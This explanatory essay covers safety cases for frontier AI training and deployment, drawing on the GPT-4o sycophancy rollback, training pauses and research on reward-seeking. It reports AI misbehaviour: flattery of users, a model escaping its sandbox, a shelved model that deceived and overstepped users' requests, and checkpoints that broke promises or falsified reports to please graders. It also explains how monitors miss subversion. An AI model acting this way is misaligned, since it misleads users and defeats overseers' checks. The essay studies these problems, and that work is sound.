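*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to both developing and deploying the most capable AI models, and counts training as part of development.

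OpenAI has since taken up the idea for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a future goal, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

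A safety case starts with a claim about a stated use, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, has published an outline that includes a claim about training objectives. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Developers should be able to claim all of the following:

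1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The developers would detect subversive reasoning.

A developer could divide the first claim, which is about the reward, into parts. One is that the reward model scores subversive behavior below honest behavior on the same task, which controlled edits and adversarial search can help test. Another is that subversion rarely earned a high reward during the actual run, which the developer has to check in the training records.

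Reading a sample of those records can miss rare subversion. Suppose a run has 10 million episodes, and reviewers read 3,000 at random without finding any rewarded subversion. That rules out only rates above about 0.1%, so the run could still contain up to 10,000 such episodes, which may be enough to teach the behavior. An automated monitor can read every episode, but the developer has to measure how many subversive episodes it misses. If the monitor catches 80% of the ones the developer plants and also flags 40 real ones, the run probably contains around 50 real ones, provided the planted episodes resemble them.

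Apollo argues that outside evaluators need deep and lasting access to verify such claims. It sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can't check what training rewarded without seeing the rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can have several kinds of favorable evidence and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

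OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 1 point. If the primary reward gets 70% of the weight and the thumbs reward 30%, a flattering answer gains 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.09 points. At β = 0.05, full optimization against the primary reward alone divides the odds of flattery by about 400, while full optimization against the mixture, which includes the same primary reward model, multiplies them by about 6.

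Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Its offline tests, run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
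- Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style.

OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

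The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because the update was trained partly on the same kind of user judgment that the test measured. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people use the model. If users rate flattery highly, the reward and the test contain the same error. The expert testers were judging something closer to what OpenAI intended, since they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

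The importance of a tester's unease is easier to see after release. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI does not report how often that happened. A company that abandoned every update that made a tester uneasy might release very little. It could instead test the concern, for example by writing a few hundred prompts in which the user is mistaken or about to do something rash, and comparing how the old and new versions respond.

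OpenAI said it would now treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, but long-term satisfaction still measures what users like, so a reward based on it would need the same tests.

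It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not include a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

### Gates before training, internal use and release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Most of the framework's requirements apply at deployment. Safeguards during development are required only if a model reaches the highest capability threshold, Critical.

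In 2026, OpenAI also stopped work at earlier points. In July, it described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks resemble real use in content and length. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The pause covered OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

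These pauses complicate the division between deciding to train and deciding to release, because a capable agent with access to tools can do harm during training or internal testing. To decide whether to train such a model, developers need some of the evidence they would otherwise collect only before release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During public deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

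OpenAI also cited behavioral evidence when it confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

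A developer that compares a model with its predecessor doesn't have to set an absolute pass mark. But if each new model is worse than the last by less than the margin of error, every one can pass while the series steadily declines. Developers should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed earlier model. The two evaluations measured only the policy's behavior, so they don't show whether a flawed reward caused the problem.

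### Good behavior for the wrong reason

Evaluators can judge a policy's behavior without knowing anything about its reward model. But a policy that behaves well in a test may have learned what its designers want, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor after release. Both kinds of policy behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designers intend, but they can behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

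The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one example, a user asked a checkpoint for a random odd number, but it returned 4 after stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented invented facts as true.

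The design is contrastive, meaning that it compares two copies of a model with opposite beliefs. The first copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy learns the reverse. Each set of beliefs comes from about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

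grader gap = (share of comprehensions from the first copy) − (share from the second copy)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model tends to side with the grader. A negative gap would mean it tends to side with the users.

The documents must describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. In early experiments, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. A model that wrote the comprehensions the grader preferred might therefore have been trying to please users instead. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, since the model could simply imitate that behavior.

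To check the method, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, had a grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The change was much smaller in a Kimi model that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, as we would expect if the method works.

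The researchers then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) |
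|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and raised the late checkpoint's odds about 68-fold. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the late checkpoint was more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over other parties also grew during training, while preferences among the other parties changed little.

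These models were not release candidates, and safety training might have changed the results. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored one party. The comparison between early and late checkpoints is less vulnerable to this problem, because both were given documents about the same parties.

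Penalizing bad behavior may not fix reward-seeking. If a policy learns only that graders penalize broken promises in one setting, it will do better in that test but remain as sensitive to graders as before. During training, even a perfect reward model could not distinguish a reward-seeking policy from one that behaves well for other reasons, since both would earn full reward. The researchers therefore recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Before a release, evaluators can also compare how the policy behaves in tests and in ordinary use, where it has less reason to expect a grader.

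### One file and four decisions

Suppose a company has one reward model for a general assistant and is considering two uses for the assistant. The low-stakes use is rewriting people's emails, which they read before sending. The high-stakes use is answering patients' questions about medicines, without a pharmacist reading the answers first. The results below are invented.

| Test | Emails | Medicines |
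|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers, labeled by specialists | 84% ± 2 | 76% ± 4 |
| Blind comparisons that best-of-16 answers win against best-of-4 answers | 57% ± 4 | 51% ± 4 |
| Correlation with expert grades, in place of a distance | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Score gained by deleting an expression of doubt | 0.05 points | 0.30 points |
| Search over 200,000 answers, as many as the training run will score | 9 failures, all unreadable | 31 failures, all giving a dose without asking what else the patient takes |
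| Score gained by deleting doubt, after removing an internal "doubt" direction | 0.04 points | 0.10 points |
| Independent judge's score as N rises to 64 | Rises throughout | Falls after N = 8 |
| Effect of an earlier length correction, from matched trials | Shorter answers, same quality | Shorter and more confident answers, accuracy down 6 points ± 4 |

**The company can release the reward model for email training.** The top-scoring answers are better than the rest, and the judge's score is still rising at N = 64. The search found failures, but they are strings that the starting policy would almost never write, so the KL penalty for producing them is far larger than any gain in score. The remaining risk is mostly a wasted run, which the company can limit by having the independent judge score checkpoints during training.

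The company should not use this reward model to train on medicine questions. The 76% accuracy might have been acceptable by itself, but the dosing failures are not. The starting policy makes this mistake in about one medicine answer in 200. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for always making it is 0.05 × log 200, or about 0.26 points, and the reward model scores these answers 0.6 points above the best safe ones, so training would make a rare and dangerous mistake common. The edits, the internal test and the matched trials all suggest that this happens because the reward model scores confident answers too highly, and that the length correction made this worse. The company should weaken or replace that correction, add the failures to the preference data, and search for failures again with a different method.

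The company trains the policy on email prompts only.

Blind judges prefer the new policy's email rewrites to the old one's in 58% of 500 comparisons, give or take 4 points. Users in an A/B test like it too, but one of the five expert testers writes that it "goes along with everything". The company therefore writes 400 draft emails that contain a factual mistake or a rash threat. The old policy points out the problem in 71% of them and the new one in 69%, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. This rules out a large decline but not a modest one. Users can reject a bad rewrite, so the company can reasonably release the new policy to volunteers first, keep measuring and keep the old version ready.

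**The company does not release the policy for medicine questions.** The policy never trained on medicine prompts, but the company still has to test it on them because habits can spread beyond the prompts where a reward applies, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models. Pharmacists read 1,000 of its answers and find six dangerous ones. At 50,000 questions a month, that rate would produce about 300 dangerous answers, and the company has decided to accept at most 5, or one in 10,000.

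Even finding no dangerous answers in 1,000 would not have been enough, because it would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, or 150 dangerous answers a month. To support a limit of one in 10,000, pharmacists would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a dangerous one. The answers should also come from conversations that are indistinguishable from real use, because the policy may answer more carefully when a conversation looks like a test.

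The company could instead have a pharmacist check every answer before the patient sees it. If pharmacists caught 95% of the dangerous answers, about 15 a month would still reach patients. To meet its limit, the company would first have to cut the policy's rate of dangerous answers from 0.6% to 0.2%.
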